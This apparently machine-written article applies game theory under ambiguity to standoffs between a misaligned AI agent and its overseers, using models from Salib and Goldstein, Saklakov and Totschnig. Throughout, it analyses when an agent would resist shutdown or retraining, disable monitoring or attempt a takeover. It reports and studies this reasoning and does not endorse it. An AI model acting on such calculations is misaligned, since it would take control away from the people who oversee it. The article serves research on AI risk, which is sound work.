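# Equilibria under ambiguity in standoffs between an AI agent and its human overseers

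## An AI agent, its overseers and odds that nobody knows

An equilibrium under ambiguity is a solution concept in game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. It describes players who each form an expectation about the other but do not fully trust that expectation. Economists have worked on such concepts since the 1990s, mostly with markets and political conflicts in mind. The concepts are also relevant to a standoff between an advanced AI agent and its human overseers, in which each side can move against the other or hold back, and neither can put a number on its chances.

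### The standoff

An AI agent is a system that pursues goals by making plans and acting on them. It is misaligned when its goals or behaviour depart from what people intend or want. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, compares several definitions of misalignment and notes that the loose ones would include a system that attached slightly too much value to people drinking green tea. A standoff requires a much stronger form of misalignment, in which the agent cares so little about human control, or so much about something else, that it would accept humanity's loss of power to achieve its goals.

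The overseers are the people and institutions able to monitor, retrain or shut down the agent. Treating them as one player is a simplification, since in practice they would include a company, its regulators and perhaps several governments. In a takeover attempt, the agent tries to gain control that the overseers could not reverse, for instance by copying itself beyond their reach and disabling their monitoring. A shutdown stops the agent from running. The agent need not value its own existence to resist a shutdown. The philosopher Goldstein points out in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that people who can turn an agent off can stop it from promoting its goals, whatever those goals are. Retraining poses a similar threat, since it may replace the agent's goals.

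People disagree about whether anyone will build such an agent. Thorstad sets out a leading argument by Joe Carlsmith, also a philosopher. Carlsmith argues that powerful agents will become feasible and that there will be strong incentives to build them, but that aligned ones will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive enough to deploy. On his argument, some of the misaligned agents will seek power over people, and this will scale up until humanity has lost control, which would be a catastrophe. Thorstad objects that an agent may find power useful without pursuing it by any means. Money serves most people's goals, yet most people would not rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they care about other things too. The recorded cases of agents learning the wrong goal, such as a game-playing agent that hoarded keys when it should have opened chests, often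 involve very simple systems. This objection bears on how likely a dangerous standoff is, but leaves open what the two sides would do in one.

Goldstein also says the question is interesting only for agents in a middle range of power. An agent far weaker than humanity poses little risk, and one far stronger would need no more strategy than a person stepping on an anthill. An agent in that range has to consider how people will respond.

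That is because a takeover attempt has no fixed odds of success. Suppose, for illustration, that an attempt succeeds seven times in ten against unprepared overseers and one time in ten against overseers on alert. If q is the chance that the overseers are on alert, the attempt succeeds with probability 0.7 − 0.6q, which could lie anywhere from 10 to 70 percent. The overseers have a similar problem. If they shut the agent down, they lose a valuable system, and whether the shutdown is worth that loss depends on what the agent was about to do and whether it has prepared for the shutdown.

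### Risk and ambiguity

One standard approach is to pick a number for q. The statistician Leonard Savage gave this approach a foundation in 1954, when he proved that anyone whose choices satisfy certain consistency conditions acts as if they assigned a probability to every event and maximised expected utility, the probability-weighted average of the possible outcomes' utilities. On this view, every uncertainty can be treated as a gamble with odds, even if those odds are only the chooser's own beliefs.

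*Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) describes choices that do not fit those axioms. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an undisclosed proportion. Someone draws one ball, and a winning bet pays 100 dollars.

| Bet | Wins on | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 30 balls | 1/3 |
| Black | 0 to 60 balls | between 0 and 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | 30 to 90 balls | between 1/3 and 1 |
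| Black or yellow | 60 balls | 2/3 |

Most people choose red when offered a bet on red or a bet on black. Most choose "black or yellow" when offered "red or yellow" or "black or yellow". Each choice looks sensible because it picks the bet with known odds, but no probabilities r, b and y for the three colours can explain both. Preferring red to black requires r > b, while preferring "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" requires b + y > r + y, and so b > r. This contradiction arises for any r, b and y, so it remains even if we drop the assumption that r is one third or suppose that the chooser suspects a rigged urn.

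Ellsberg put such bets to leading economists and decision theorists and gave them time to reconsider. Paul Samuelson and Gerard Debreu kept to Savage's conditions, but Jacob Marschak cheerfully broke them, and Savage himself broke them too. The group was small and informal, and the bets were hypothetical, but Machina and Siniscalchi (2013) report in *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion* that later experimenters have confirmed the pattern.

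Economists speak of risk when the probabilities are known and of ambiguity when they are not. They often credit Frank Knight with drawing this distinction in 1921. Machina and Siniscalchi think this misreads him. In their reading, Knight was asking whether a situation offers an objective basis for measuring probabilities, and he expected people to form estimates even when it offers none.

A person who prefers the known odds in Ellsberg's urn is ambiguity-averse, one who is indifferent within each pair of bets is ambiguity-neutral, and one who prefers the unknown odds is ambiguity-loving. According to *Ambiguity and Social Interaction* (Eichberger, Kelsey and Schipper, 2007), most experimental subjects become more cautious when probabilities are undefined, but a significant minority do the opposite, and the same person may be pessimistic in one situation and optimistic in another. It would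 therefore be rash to assume that an AI agent or its overseers are ambiguity-averse.

Urns are a tidy case. Ellsberg tied ambiguity more generally to the quality of a person's information: how much there is, how reliable it is, and whether it conflicts. Among the situations he thought likely to be ambiguous were the results of research and development and the tactics of an unfamiliar opponent. Game theorists call doubt about what an opponent will do strategic ambiguity. (In diplomacy the same phrase means deliberate vagueness, which is a different thing.)

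### Choosing by the worst case

If no single probability describes what a person believes, a set of them might. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, proposed that a person with too little information to settle on one probability distribution considers a whole set C of them and judges each option by the least favourable member. For an option a with utility u, the value is

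V(a) = min Eₚ[u(a)], taken over every p in C,

where Eₚ is the expected value under the distribution p. The person then picks the option with the highest V, hence the name maxmin expected utility.

In Ellsberg's urn, let C contain every possible mix of black and yellow, and let winning have utility 1 and losing 0. Red is worth 1/3 and black is worth 0, because the worst case has no black balls. "Red or yellow" is worth 1/3 and "black or yellow" is worth 2/3. Both of the usual choices follow, and they also follow from much milder doubts. A person sure that there are between 20 and 40 black balls would value black at 20/90 and red at 30/90, and would value "red or yellow" at 50/90 and "black or yellow" at 60/90.

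Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the rule from conditions on preferences, as Savage had done for expected utility. The distinctive condition is that hedging between two equally attractive bets is never worse than taking either one alone. Suppose someone finds a bet on black and a bet on yellow equally attractive, and a fair coin decides between them after the ball is drawn. The chance of winning is 1/3 whatever the mix of black and yellow, because the two colours together make up two thirds of the balls. An ambiguity-neutral person would see no gain in the coin, but a maxmin chooser who considers every mix possible would value the hedged bet at 1/3 and either bet alone at 0.

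Going entirely by the worst case is extreme, and it leaves no room for optimists. A common generalisation puts a weight α on the worst case and the remainder on the best:

V(a) = α · min Eₚ[u(a)] + (1 − α) · max Eₚ[u(a)], both taken over every p in C.

With α = 1 this is maxmin expected utility, and with α = 0 the person looks only at the best case. If C contains every mix of black and yellow, a bet on black is worth (1 − α) · 2/3, which is less than the 1/3 for red exactly when α exceeds one half. The other pair of bets gives the same threshold. A person can therefore make the usual choices while giving considerable weight to the best case. This fits Ellsberg's own account, in which people act as if the worst were somewhat more likely than their best estimates imply, without actually expecting it.

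Attitudes to ambiguity are distinct from risk aversion, which comes from the curvature of u. If each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before, a person prefers a sure sum to a gamble with the same average payout, even when the odds are known. Someone whose utility is the square root of their winnings would take 40 dollars for certain (utility 6.3) over an even chance of 100 dollars (expected utility 5). Curvature cannot explain the choices in Ellsberg's urn, because every bet pays either 100 dollars or nothing, and anyone who likes money will rank such bets only by the chance of winning. Eichberger and colleagues cite evidence that some people are risk-averse and ambiguity-loving, while others are the reverse.

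Risk aversion and ambiguity aversion can still produce the same behaviour. *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity* (Blanchet, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies a planner who divides protective resources among, for example, buildings in an earthquake zone without knowing how strongly their collapses are correlated. In the paper's main model, which uses the α rule, the planner always avoids ambiguity about the total damage if and only if α = 1 or the planner is risk-averse. An observer who sees only the planner's caution therefore cannot tell what causes it. Similarly, an engineer who had made an AI agent cautious about gambles with known odds could not infer from that caution how it would behave when the odds were unknown.

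### Best replies and Nash equilibrium

Unlike an urn, an opponent responds to the person betting, and game theory has its own terms for this. For example, two ice-cream sellers each choose in the morning between a beach with 100 customers and a park with 40. A seller alone at a spot serves everyone there. If both go to the same place, the established seller gets 70 percent of the trade and the newcomer 30 percent. Each cell gives the established seller's customers, then the newcomer's.

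| | Newcomer at beach | Newcomer at park |
|---|---|---|
| Established seller at beach | 70, 30 | 100, 40 |
| Established seller at park | 40, 100 | 28, 12 |

A best reply is the action that does best against a given action by the other player. If the established seller is at the beach, the newcomer's best reply is the park (40 customers rather than 30), and if the established seller is at the park, it is the beach (100 rather than 12). For the established seller, the beach dominates the park, meaning that it is the better action whatever the newcomer does. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of actions in which each is a best reply to the other, so neither player would gain by changing action alone. This game has only one, with the established seller at the beach and the newcomer at the park, but other games can have several.

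Nash equilibrium is a condition on actions, but it also assumes that each player has correct beliefs about what the others will do and acts on them without reservation. The newcomer goes to the park because they expect the rival to go to the beach, and in this example they need to be very confident of that. If the rival goes to the beach with probability p, the newcomer can expect 12 + 28p customers at the park and 100 − 70p at the beach, so the park is better only when p is above roughly 0.9. A newcomer who has no idea what the rival will do and goes by the worst case compares 12 customers at the park with 30 at the beach and chooses the beach, so both sellers end up there.

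Ambiguity can also have the opposite effect. Suppose the newcomer believes only that p lies between 0.7 and 1. The worst case is 31.6 customers at the park and 30 at the beach, so an ambiguity-averse newcomer stays at the park. An ambiguity-neutral newcomer who settled on the midpoint, 0.85, would go to the beach. The effect of ambiguity depends on its degree and on which action has the lower worst-case payoff.

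Eichberger and colleagues make the general point that ordinary probabilities cannot represent players who lack confidence in their own beliefs. They instead use capacities, which measure belief but need not add up as probabilities do.

### Why confidence is hard to come by

In some settings, it is a fair approximation to assume that the parties' beliefs are confident and correct. Rival firms that have competed on price for twenty years, for example, know a good deal about each other's behaviour. The approximation is worse for political conflicts. Eichberger and colleagues argue that the parties struggle to form exact probability judgements because each conflict is unique, and they give the Northern Ireland peace process as an example.

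The odds would be even harder to know in a standoff between an AI agent and its overseers. Goldstein observes that there is no track record of wars between AIs and humanity, whereas human adversaries have often fought over the same ground before, with weapons both sides have seen in use. The overseers would also struggle to judge the agent's strength, since AI capabilities are hard to measure and a test score does not translate into a chance of victory. Each side may also find the other's reasoning opaque. An AI system develops its strategies in training, without anyone writing them down, and people have limited insight into how it will pursue its goals. Goldstein adds that the two sides may analyse the same evidence quite differently.

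The agent may be able to predict its overseers better than they can predict it. An agent trained on a large amount of human writing could have learned how people usually behave, and the overseers have no comparable source of information about the agent. But human writing contains no record of how governments and companies respond to a real takeover attempt by an AI, so the agent may also have to guess how they would respond, which is what matters most to it.

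Such doubt can lead an ambiguity-averse agent either to hold back or to strike, depending on whether the outcome of holding back is also uncertain. Suppose the agent whose attempt succeeds with a probability somewhere between 0.1 and 0.7 gives a successful takeover utility 1 and a failed one 0. If holding back is safe and worth 0.3, an ambiguity-neutral agent that uses the midpoint, 0.4, makes the attempt, while a maxmin agent, which assumes the worst case, 0.1, holds back. But suppose holding back is worth 0.8 if the overseers leave the agent alone and nothing if they shut it down, and the chance of a shutdown could be anything from 0 to 90 percent. The neutral agent, again using midpoints, values holding back at 0.44 and waits. The maxmin agent values it at 0.08, less than the 0.1 it assigns to an attempt, and strikes. The overseers may face the same reversal when they decide whether to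 shut the agent down, so doubt about the other side could lead each side to hold back or to strike first.

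## Which game the standoff is

What each side stands to gain or lose determines whether doubts about the other side change anyone's behaviour. In some games one action is best whatever the opponent does, so doubt makes no difference. In others, a small doubt is enough to start a fight. Published models of conflict between AI and humanity differ on which kind of game it would be.

### Attack or ignore

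Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (*Virginia Law Review*), offer what they believe is the first formal model of strategic competition between humans and human-level AI. The article starts from current law, under which an AI system is its developer's property and the developer may alter or delete it at will. A company whose agent shares 40 percent of its goals would rather have one that shares 80 percent, so it has a strong incentive to retrain or replace its current agent. The agent has an equally strong incentive to resist. If it does, the company can call on the police and eventually the government, so the agent has a reason to disable anyone who might help the company.

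In Salib and Goldstein's model, each side either attacks, which means trying to disempower the other permanently, or ignores the other and pursues its own projects. Shutdown, retraining and total control all count as human attacks. The model leaves out limited attacks because an agent that harmed only the executive who ordered its shutdown would face reprisals from everyone else, and people who disabled an agent only temporarily could expect it to return. Each cell of the payoff matrix gives the AI's payoff first, then the humans'.

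| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 |
| AI ignores | 0, 5000 | 3000, 3000 |

The standoff is a prisoner's dilemma. Against an opponent that ignores it, a side gets 5000 by attacking and 3000 by ignoring. Against an opponent that attacks, it gets 1000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring. Attacking therefore strictly dominates ignoring, and the only Nash equilibrium is mutual attack, even though both sides would do better if they ignored each other.

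Four assumptions produce these payoffs:

- A successful attack is valuable, because the winner gains resources that the loser would have used.
- Attacks are costly. They use up resources, cause collateral damage and expose the attacker to a counterattack.
- The offence has the advantage, so it is better to attack than to be caught defending.
- Two attacks destroy more than one. In the table, a lone attack reduces the total from 6000 to 5000, and mutual attack reduces it to 2000.

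Which game the standoff is depends only on the order of the payoffs. If a lone attacker got 2500 instead of 5000, perhaps because the war would ruin most of what it hoped to seize, each side would prefer peace as long as the other kept it, and the standoff would be an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt. If mutual attack instead gave each side −1000 rather than 1000, the standoff would be a game of chicken, because submitting to an attack would be better than fighting back and each side would want to attack only if the other did not.

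Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that either game could describe the standoff. They chose the prisoner's dilemma because it applies to many kinds of lawless conflict and because it is the hardest of the three to escape. The difficulty of escaping a prisoner's dilemma is a good reason to prepare for one, but it is not evidence that one will arise.

### Why doubt cannot change a prisoner's dilemma

If the standoff is a prisoner's dilemma and the sides play it once, ambiguity about the opponent has no effect on what they do. The proof is short. Let action a strictly dominate action b, and let d be the smallest margin by which a beats b against any of the opponent's actions. In the game above, a is attacking, b is ignoring, and d is 1000. For any probability distribution p over the opponent's actions,

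Eₚ[u(a)] ≥ Eₚ[u(b)] + d,

because a pays at least d more in every case. The inequality holds for every p in the set C that a player facing ambiguity considers, so it also holds for the least favourable:

min Eₚ[u(a)] ≥ min Eₚ[u(b)] + d, with both minima taken over every p in C.

The most favourable expected value is also higher for a, and so is any weighted average of the least and most favourable values. Pessimists, optimists and players with no doubts will therefore all choose a. The result extends to capacities because Choquet expected utility, the rule for computing an expected value from a capacity, also ranks an option higher if it pays more in every case.

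Making an agent more cautious about uncertain opponents would therefore achieve nothing in this game, and neither would overseers' attempts to keep the agent uncertain. This result depends on two conditions, the first of which is that the game is played only once. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player must also guess how the opponent will respond in later rounds, so ambiguity can matter again.

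The second condition is that the payoffs are known. Suppose the 5000 in the table is the expected value of a 50 percent chance of 10,000. If the true chance could be as low as 20 percent, a maxmin player confident that its opponent would not attack would value a lone attack at 2000. Peace is worth 3000, so the player would not attack. Doubt about who would win can therefore restrain a player in cases where doubt about the opponent's intentions is not enough.

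### What contracts would change

Salib and Goldstein want to change the payoffs by giving AIs legal rights. They first consider a right not to be deleted or reprogrammed. Humans can then exploit the AI's labour or ignore the AI, and the AI can obey or attack. If humans exploit and the AI obeys, the AI gets 1500 and the humans get 3500. This is an equilibrium because the AI would get only 1000 by attacking, and the humans would get only 3000 by ignoring the AI.

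But this peace depends on the exact payoffs. If a lone attack were worth 3999 instead of 5000, the humans would have to give up at least 1000 to keep the AI obedient, which would leave them with less than the 3000 they could get by ignoring it. The promise is also hard to believe, because the humans would gain by withdrawing any protection they gave the AI.

"AI Rights for Human Safety" therefore favors giving AI agents rights to make contracts, own property and sue. A contract not to attack would be useless, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it. Ordinary contracts are small enough to enforce. An agent might design a vaccine in return for computing time, and both sides would gain. In the model, each exchange is worth 3 to each side, and an attack ends trading for good. After 1667 exchanges each side has earned 5001, slightly more than it could have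 gained from a lone attack.

| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 |
| AI trades | 0, 5000 | more than 5000 each |

Salib and Goldstein point out that this is an assurance game. Peace is now an equilibrium, but so is mutual attack. They expect the two sides to settle on peace because trade would eventually be worth far more than conquest, and they suggest that granting the rights would itself signal that humans intend to cooperate.

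The longer the trading is expected to last, the less trust it requires. Let T be the total value of trade to each side and q the probability that the other side attacks. Trading is worth (1 − q)T, and attacking is worth 1000q + 5000(1 − q). If T is 5001, trading is better only when q is below about 0.1 percent. With 2000 exchanges, T is 6000 and trading is better when q is below 50 percent. With 3000 exchanges, the threshold rises to 80 percent.

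These figures ignore discounting, the practice of valuing later gains less than earlier ones. If each exchange counts for γ times as much as the one before, an endless series is worth 3/(1 − γ), which exceeds 5000 only if γ is above 0.9994. If γ is lower, no number of exchanges would outweigh a successful attack. Salib and Goldstein therefore understate the problem when they say that discounting would in general just mean that more exchanges were needed.

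### An agent that expects a shutdown

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, starts from the agent's own calculation. The agent earns a reward r in each period. As long as it cooperates, there is a fixed probability p in each period that the overseers shut it down, after which it earns nothing. It can instead take over. That costs it c, along with the current period's reward, but it then earns r in every later period without interruption. With a discount factor γ, the two policies are worth

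cooperate: r / (1 − γ(1 − p))

take over: γr / (1 − γ) − c.

Saklakov calls the value of taking over minus the value of cooperating the confrontation incentive, Δ. With r = 1, γ = 0.99 and a 1 percent chance of shutdown per period, cooperating is worth 50.25 and taking over is worth 99 − c, so the agent would accept any cost c up to 48.75 periods' reward. A less patient agent, with γ = 0.9, would accept a cost of only 3.74 to escape a 10 percent chance of shutdown per period.

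The overseers then enter as a second player who can trust the agent or preempt it. Under Saklakov's equilibrium criterion, a peaceful equilibrium can exist if Δ is negative, but not if Δ is zero or positive. Overseers who know that the agent loses nothing by fighting will preempt it. The result assumes that both sides are rational and know each other's incentives.

It also assumes that a takeover always succeeds, which removes much of the uncertainty that would make a real standoff difficult. Suppose instead that a failed takeover ends in shutdown, that the loss is one period's reward, and that the attempt succeeds with probability s. The attempt is then worth 99s − 1 in the first example, which beats cooperation only if s is above about 52 percent. An agent that knew only that s was between 10 and 70 percent could not tell whether Δ was positive.

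The fixed shutdown probability, p, removes the rest, because it replaces a decision that the overseers have yet to make. Saklakov notes that Δ would rise if the agent expected an imminent shutdown, but holds it constant. In a peaceful equilibrium the overseers trust the agent, so p should be zero. Δ is then −(c + r), which is negative even if a takeover costs nothing. In this model, then, the agent's only motive for a takeover is to avoid being shut down. With γ = 0.99 and a cost of 10, that motive is sufficient once p exceeds about one in 800 per period. Δ therefore depends partly on the agent's belief about the overseers and is not a fixed property of the agent.

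That conclusion depends on the agent earning the same reward before and after a takeover. If controlling more resources raised its reward from 1 to 1.1, a takeover would be worth 108.9 − c, compared with 100 for cooperating under overseers who would never shut it down. The agent would then attack for gain, even with no shutdown to fear, as long as the cost c was below 8.9.

### The mutual-fear game

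An agent that would attack only out of fear fits an argument in *War or peace between humanity and artificial intelligence* (Totschnig, 2025). Totschnig thinks earlier writers focused on AIs that carry out their instructions in unforeseen ways, and neglected the possibility that an AI might see people as a threat to its existence and deliberately try to eliminate them. According to *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (Mossakowski and Grass, 2026), he models the situation as an assurance game and argues that even a brief period in which each side could destroy the other might push them into war.

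The mutual-fear game is a simple example of such a situation. Each side can show restraint or strike. Each cell gives the agent's payoff, then the overseers'. These payoffs are illustrative, not estimates.

| | Overseers restrain | Overseers strike |
|---|---|---|
| Agent restrains | 4, 4 | −9, 3 |
| Agent strikes | 3, −9 | 0, 0 |

Each side does best to match what it expects the other to do. Restraint gives it 4 rather than 3 if the other side shows restraint, and striking gives it 0 rather than −9 if the other side strikes. The game therefore has two pure-strategy Nash equilibria, mutual restraint and mutual strikes, and both sides prefer the first.

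Preferring mutual restraint does not guarantee that the two sides will reach it. If the other side strikes with probability q, restraint has an expected payoff of 4 − 13q and striking has an expected payoff of 3 − 3q, so restraint is better only when q is below one tenth. The threshold is low because a side that strikes an opponent that would have held back lowers its payoff by 1, while a side that holds back against an opponent that strikes lowers its payoff by 9. Each side needs to be more than 90 percent confident that the other will hold back, and must also consider whether the other side is that confident in it.

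A third equilibrium is mixed, meaning that each side chooses at random between its two actions, here striking with probability 1/10. Each side is then indifferent between the two. This equilibrium is fragile, because a side that thought the other even slightly more likely than that to strike would strike for certain.

### The deterrence game

In the deterrence game, the agent would gain from taking over if the overseers were unprepared, and otherwise prefers to comply. The overseers do not want to destroy it. They choose between a relaxed posture, which lets the agent work freely, and a forceful one, with close monitoring, tight limits on access and staff ready to cut the power. These payoffs are also illustrative, with the agent's listed first.

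| | Overseers relaxed | Overseers forceful |
|---|---|---|
| Agent complies | 4, 5 | 2, 3 |
| Agent attempts takeover | 10, −20 | −10, 0 |

The forceful posture lowers both sides' payoffs by 2 if the agent complies, because the agent has less freedom and the overseers get less useful work from it. If the agent makes an attempt, the posture saves the overseers from a disaster.

No pair of definite choices is stable. The agent attempts a takeover if the overseers are relaxed, but the overseers prefer to be forceful if it attempts one. The agent complies if the overseers are forceful, but they prefer to be relaxed if it complies. The only Nash equilibrium is therefore mixed. If the overseers are forceful with probability f, the agent's expected payoff is 4 − 2f from complying and 10 − 20f from attempting a takeover, and these are equal when f = 1/3. If the agent attempts a takeover with probability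 t, the overseers' expected payoff is 5 − 25t from being relaxed and 3 − 3t from being forceful, and these are equal when t = 1/11.

In equilibrium, the overseers are forceful one time in three and the agent attempts a takeover one time in eleven. The probability that the agent attempts a takeover while the overseers are relaxed is 1/11 × 2/3, or about 6 percent.

A common reading of a mixed equilibrium treats the probabilities as each side's beliefs about the other, so neither has to choose at random. The agent thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the overseers are forceful, and the overseers think there is a one-in-eleven chance that the agent will attempt a takeover. On this reading, the equilibrium requires each side to hold exactly the belief that leaves it indifferent between its options.

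Each side's probability also depends on the other side's payoffs. If the overseers lost 100 instead of 20 in a successful takeover, the chance of an attempt would fall to 1/51, but the overseers would still be forceful one time in three. If the agent's gain from a successful takeover rose from 10 to 20, the overseers would be forceful four times in seven, and the chance of an attempt would stay at 1/11. In the Nash equilibrium, a greater temptation makes the overseers more vigilant but doesn't make an attempt more likely, because the overseers know exactly how tempted the agent is and adjust to it.

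### Which circumstances fit which game

The standoff is a prisoner's dilemma only if each side would want to remove the other even if it were certain that the other was harmless. A company may well want to remove a harmless agent if it has a better-aligned replacement ready, and an agent might want to remove harmless people if it could then use every computer in the world.

The mutual-fear game fits better when each side is useful to the other. The agent may need people to run power stations and replace hardware, while the overseers may depend on its work. Salib and Goldstein argue that people could remain useful even to an agent that was better than them at everything. Such an agent could gain by paying people to do routine maintenance and spending its own time on more valuable work. Economists call this comparative advantage. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that the argument has limits.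 For instance, if a shortage of energy held the agent back, keeping people alive might use more energy than their work was worth.

Mutual fear arises only if a first strike would be decisive as well as useful. If each side could survive an attack and respond, it would have less reason to rush to attack.

The deterrence game fits a standoff in which the agent would rather be in control, the overseers can protect themselves without destroying it, and the agent cannot see their precautions. The last condition matters because an agent that could observe a forceful posture before acting would comply. The overseers would then get a payoff of 3, slightly more than the 2.73 they can expect in the mixed equilibrium.

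A standoff might change from one game to another. An agent that became much more capable could find people less useful and a takeover easier, which would turn mutual fear into deterrence or a prisoner's dilemma. Overseers may not notice the change, or may never have known which game they were in, though they should act differently in each. Visible precautions prevent an attempt in the deterrence game, but in the mutual-fear game an agent might mistake them for preparations to strike, and a little extra suspicion could be enough to make it strike first.

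Totschnig's own proposal has the opposite weakness. According to Mossakowski and Grass, he argues that humanity's best option is to surrender first if the chance that the AI has cooperative motives is above a fairly moderate threshold. Surrender would work in the mutual-fear game, because an agent that knew it was safe would get 4 from restraint and only 3 from striking, but an agent with the payoffs of the deterrence game would strike.

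### What a single player leaves out

All these models have one player on each side. Salib and Goldstein point out that classic models of war treat whole states as single players, and they think this may be accurate for AI. Many copies of one system with identical goals could act as a single decision-maker, and the first such system might draw investment away from potential rivals.

The assumption that peace is better than a lone strike is harder to defend on the human side. Salib and Goldstein observe that the company gets most of the benefit of shutting down a misaligned agent, while anyone might suffer from the agent's retaliation. A company could therefore be more willing to strike than humanity as a whole would want. In the mutual-fear game, the overseers get 3 from a lone strike and 4 from peace. Suppose instead that a company with a replacement ready makes the decision and values a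 successful shutdown at 5. Striking then dominates restraint for the company. An agent that understands this will strike too, so mutual strikes become the only equilibrium, even though the agent's payoffs have not changed.

Trust is also harder to sustain when a side has several players. Saklakov conjectures that one agent with something to gain from fighting could destabilise a world in which all the others preferred peace, and worries that human factions might compete for control of an agent. For example, suppose that an agent faces ten groups, each able to shut it down and each with an independent 2 percent chance of trying. The chance that at least one of them tries is about 18 percent. In the mutual-fear game, restraint stops being the better choice at 10 percent, so the agent would have reason to strike even though each group is unlikely to try to shut it down.

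The groups may also disagree in public about what to do, which would give the agent conflicting evidence about how they will act together. Ellsberg associated conflicting information with ambiguity, so dividing a side into several players can change both the odds and how uncertain its opponent is.

Mossakowski and Grass consider Totschnig's model too static, because it reduces the choice to attack or surrender and gives each player only one turn. They think people could show their willingness to cooperate through earlier dealings with AI systems. Such a record might raise an agent's confidence above the 90 percent that restraint requires, but the agent could still doubt that people who cooperated when little was at stake would do so when they felt threatened.

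## How equilibrium is defined when players doubt their beliefs about each other

In a Nash equilibrium, each player expects the other to choose a best reply. Equilibrium concepts for ambiguity keep this expectation but allow players to trust it only partly. Defining such an equilibrium requires a measure of belief that can represent doubt and a rule for making choices based on that measure.

### Beliefs that need not add up

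A capacity v assigns every set of the opponent's actions a number from 0 to 1. The empty set gets 0, the set of all actions gets 1, and no set gets a lower number than any of its subsets. Probabilities also meet these conditions, but a capacity's values for an event and its opposite don't have to add up to 1, as probabilities must.

Suppose the newcomer in the ice-cream example has a belief of 0.7 that the established seller will go to the beach and a belief of 0 that the seller will go to the park. The remaining 0.3 is doubt, which supports only the claim that the seller will go to one place or the other. This gap, 1 − v(A) − v(not A), is a common measure of how ambiguous a player finds an event A.

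A capacity is convex if, for all sets A and B,

v(A or B) ≥ v(A) + v(B) − v(A and B).

When the opponent has only two actions, convexity means that the beliefs in them add up to at most 1, as the newcomer's do. According to *Optimism and Pessimism in Games* (Eichberger and Kelsey, 2013), David Schmeidler, who developed the theory in 1989, argued that convex capacities represent ambiguity aversion.

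Weights of 0.7 and 0 do not make a proper average, so a player with such beliefs cannot compute an expected value in the ordinary way. The Choquet integral solves this problem. For one of the player's options, list the opponent's actions from the one that gives the player the highest payoff, x₁, to the one that gives the lowest, xₙ. The option's value is

V = x₁ · v(1) + x₂ · [v(1, 2) − v(1)] + … + xₙ · [1 − v(1, …, n−1)],

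where v(1, 2) is the belief that the opponent will choose one of the first two actions on the list. Each payoff's weight is the amount by which belief grows when its action joins the better ones, and the worst payoff gets whatever is left. Choquet expected utility is the rule of choosing the option with the highest V.

At the park, the newcomer would serve 40 customers if the rival went to the beach and 12 if the rival also came to the park. The newcomer's belief in the better case is 0.7, so the park is worth 40 × 0.7 + 12 × 0.3 = 31.6. At the beach, the newcomer would serve 100 customers if the rival went to the park and 30 if the rival also came to the beach. The newcomer's belief in the better case here is 0, so the beach is worth 100 × 0 + 30 × 1 = 30. The newcomer therefore chooses the park.

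The weight on the rival going to the park is 0.3 in the first calculation and 0 in the second, because the unassigned belief goes each time to whichever of the rival's moves would hurt the newcomer more. A single probability distribution would give the move the same weight in both calculations.

### Why a convex capacity agrees with maxmin

These are the values that the maxmin newcomer reached earlier with a probability between 0.7 and 1 that the rival would go to the beach. The core of a capacity v is the set of probability distributions p that give every event A at least as much as the capacity does, so p(A) ≥ v(A). For the newcomer, these are the distributions that give the beach at least 0.7. Schmeidler showed that if a capacity is convex, the Choquet value of any option equals its lowest expected value over the core, which is why the two sets of values match.

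To see why, take one option and number the opponent's actions from best to worst for the player choosing it. Let w be the weights that the Choquet integral puts on these actions. They are never negative and add up to 1, so w is a probability distribution. Any p in the core gives action 1 a probability of at least v(1), which is exactly its weight under w. It gives actions 1 and 2 together at least v(1, 2), which is again their weight under w, and so on down the list. The expected payoff under p therefore cannot be lower than under w. Convexity guarantees that w is also in the core, so the Choquet value is the lowest expected payoff over the core. This holds for every option, so the two rules rank all options the same way.

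Without convexity, the core can be empty. For example, if the newcomer's beliefs were 0.7 for the beach and 0.5 for the park, no probability distribution could give each place at least that much.

Maxmin is the more general rule when the opponent has three or more actions, because a set of probabilities can have a shape that no capacity produces. *Location Invariance and Games with Ambiguity* (Hartmann and Kelsey, 2024) describes a ball-shaped set and the core of a capacity that differ even though they give every event the same lowest and highest probabilities. In the example games each side has only two actions, so the two approaches coincide.

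### Doubt in two numbers

General capacities are unwieldy. Against an opponent with ten possible actions, a probability distribution takes 9 numbers to specify and a capacity takes about a thousand. Eichberger and colleagues therefore use neo-additive capacities, which take 11. A neo-additive capacity starts from an ordinary probability distribution π, which describes what the player expects the opponent to do. It adds a pessimism weight γ and an optimism weight λ, which are at least 0 and add up to at most 1. (This γ has nothing to do with the discount factor in the earlier models.) For any set A other than the empty set and the set of all actions,

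v(A) = λ + (1 − γ − λ) · π(A).

The Choquet value of an option a is then

V(a) = γ · worst payoff + λ · best payoff + (1 − γ − λ) · Eπ[u(a)],

where the worst and best payoffs range over everything the opponent could do, including actions that π rules out. With two actions the formula follows directly from the earlier one. The action that leads to the best payoff has a belief of λ + (1 − γ − λ) · π(best), which leaves γ + (1 − γ − λ) · π(worst) for the other.

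Several familiar rules are limiting cases:

| Weights | What the player maximises |
|---|---|
| γ = 0, λ = 0 | ordinary expected utility |
| γ = 1, λ = 0 | the worst payoff |
| γ = 0, λ = 1 | the best payoff |
| γ + λ = 1 | a fixed mixture of the worst and best payoffs (the Hurwicz criterion) |

In the last three cases π drops out of the formula, and the player's expectations about the opponent no longer matter.

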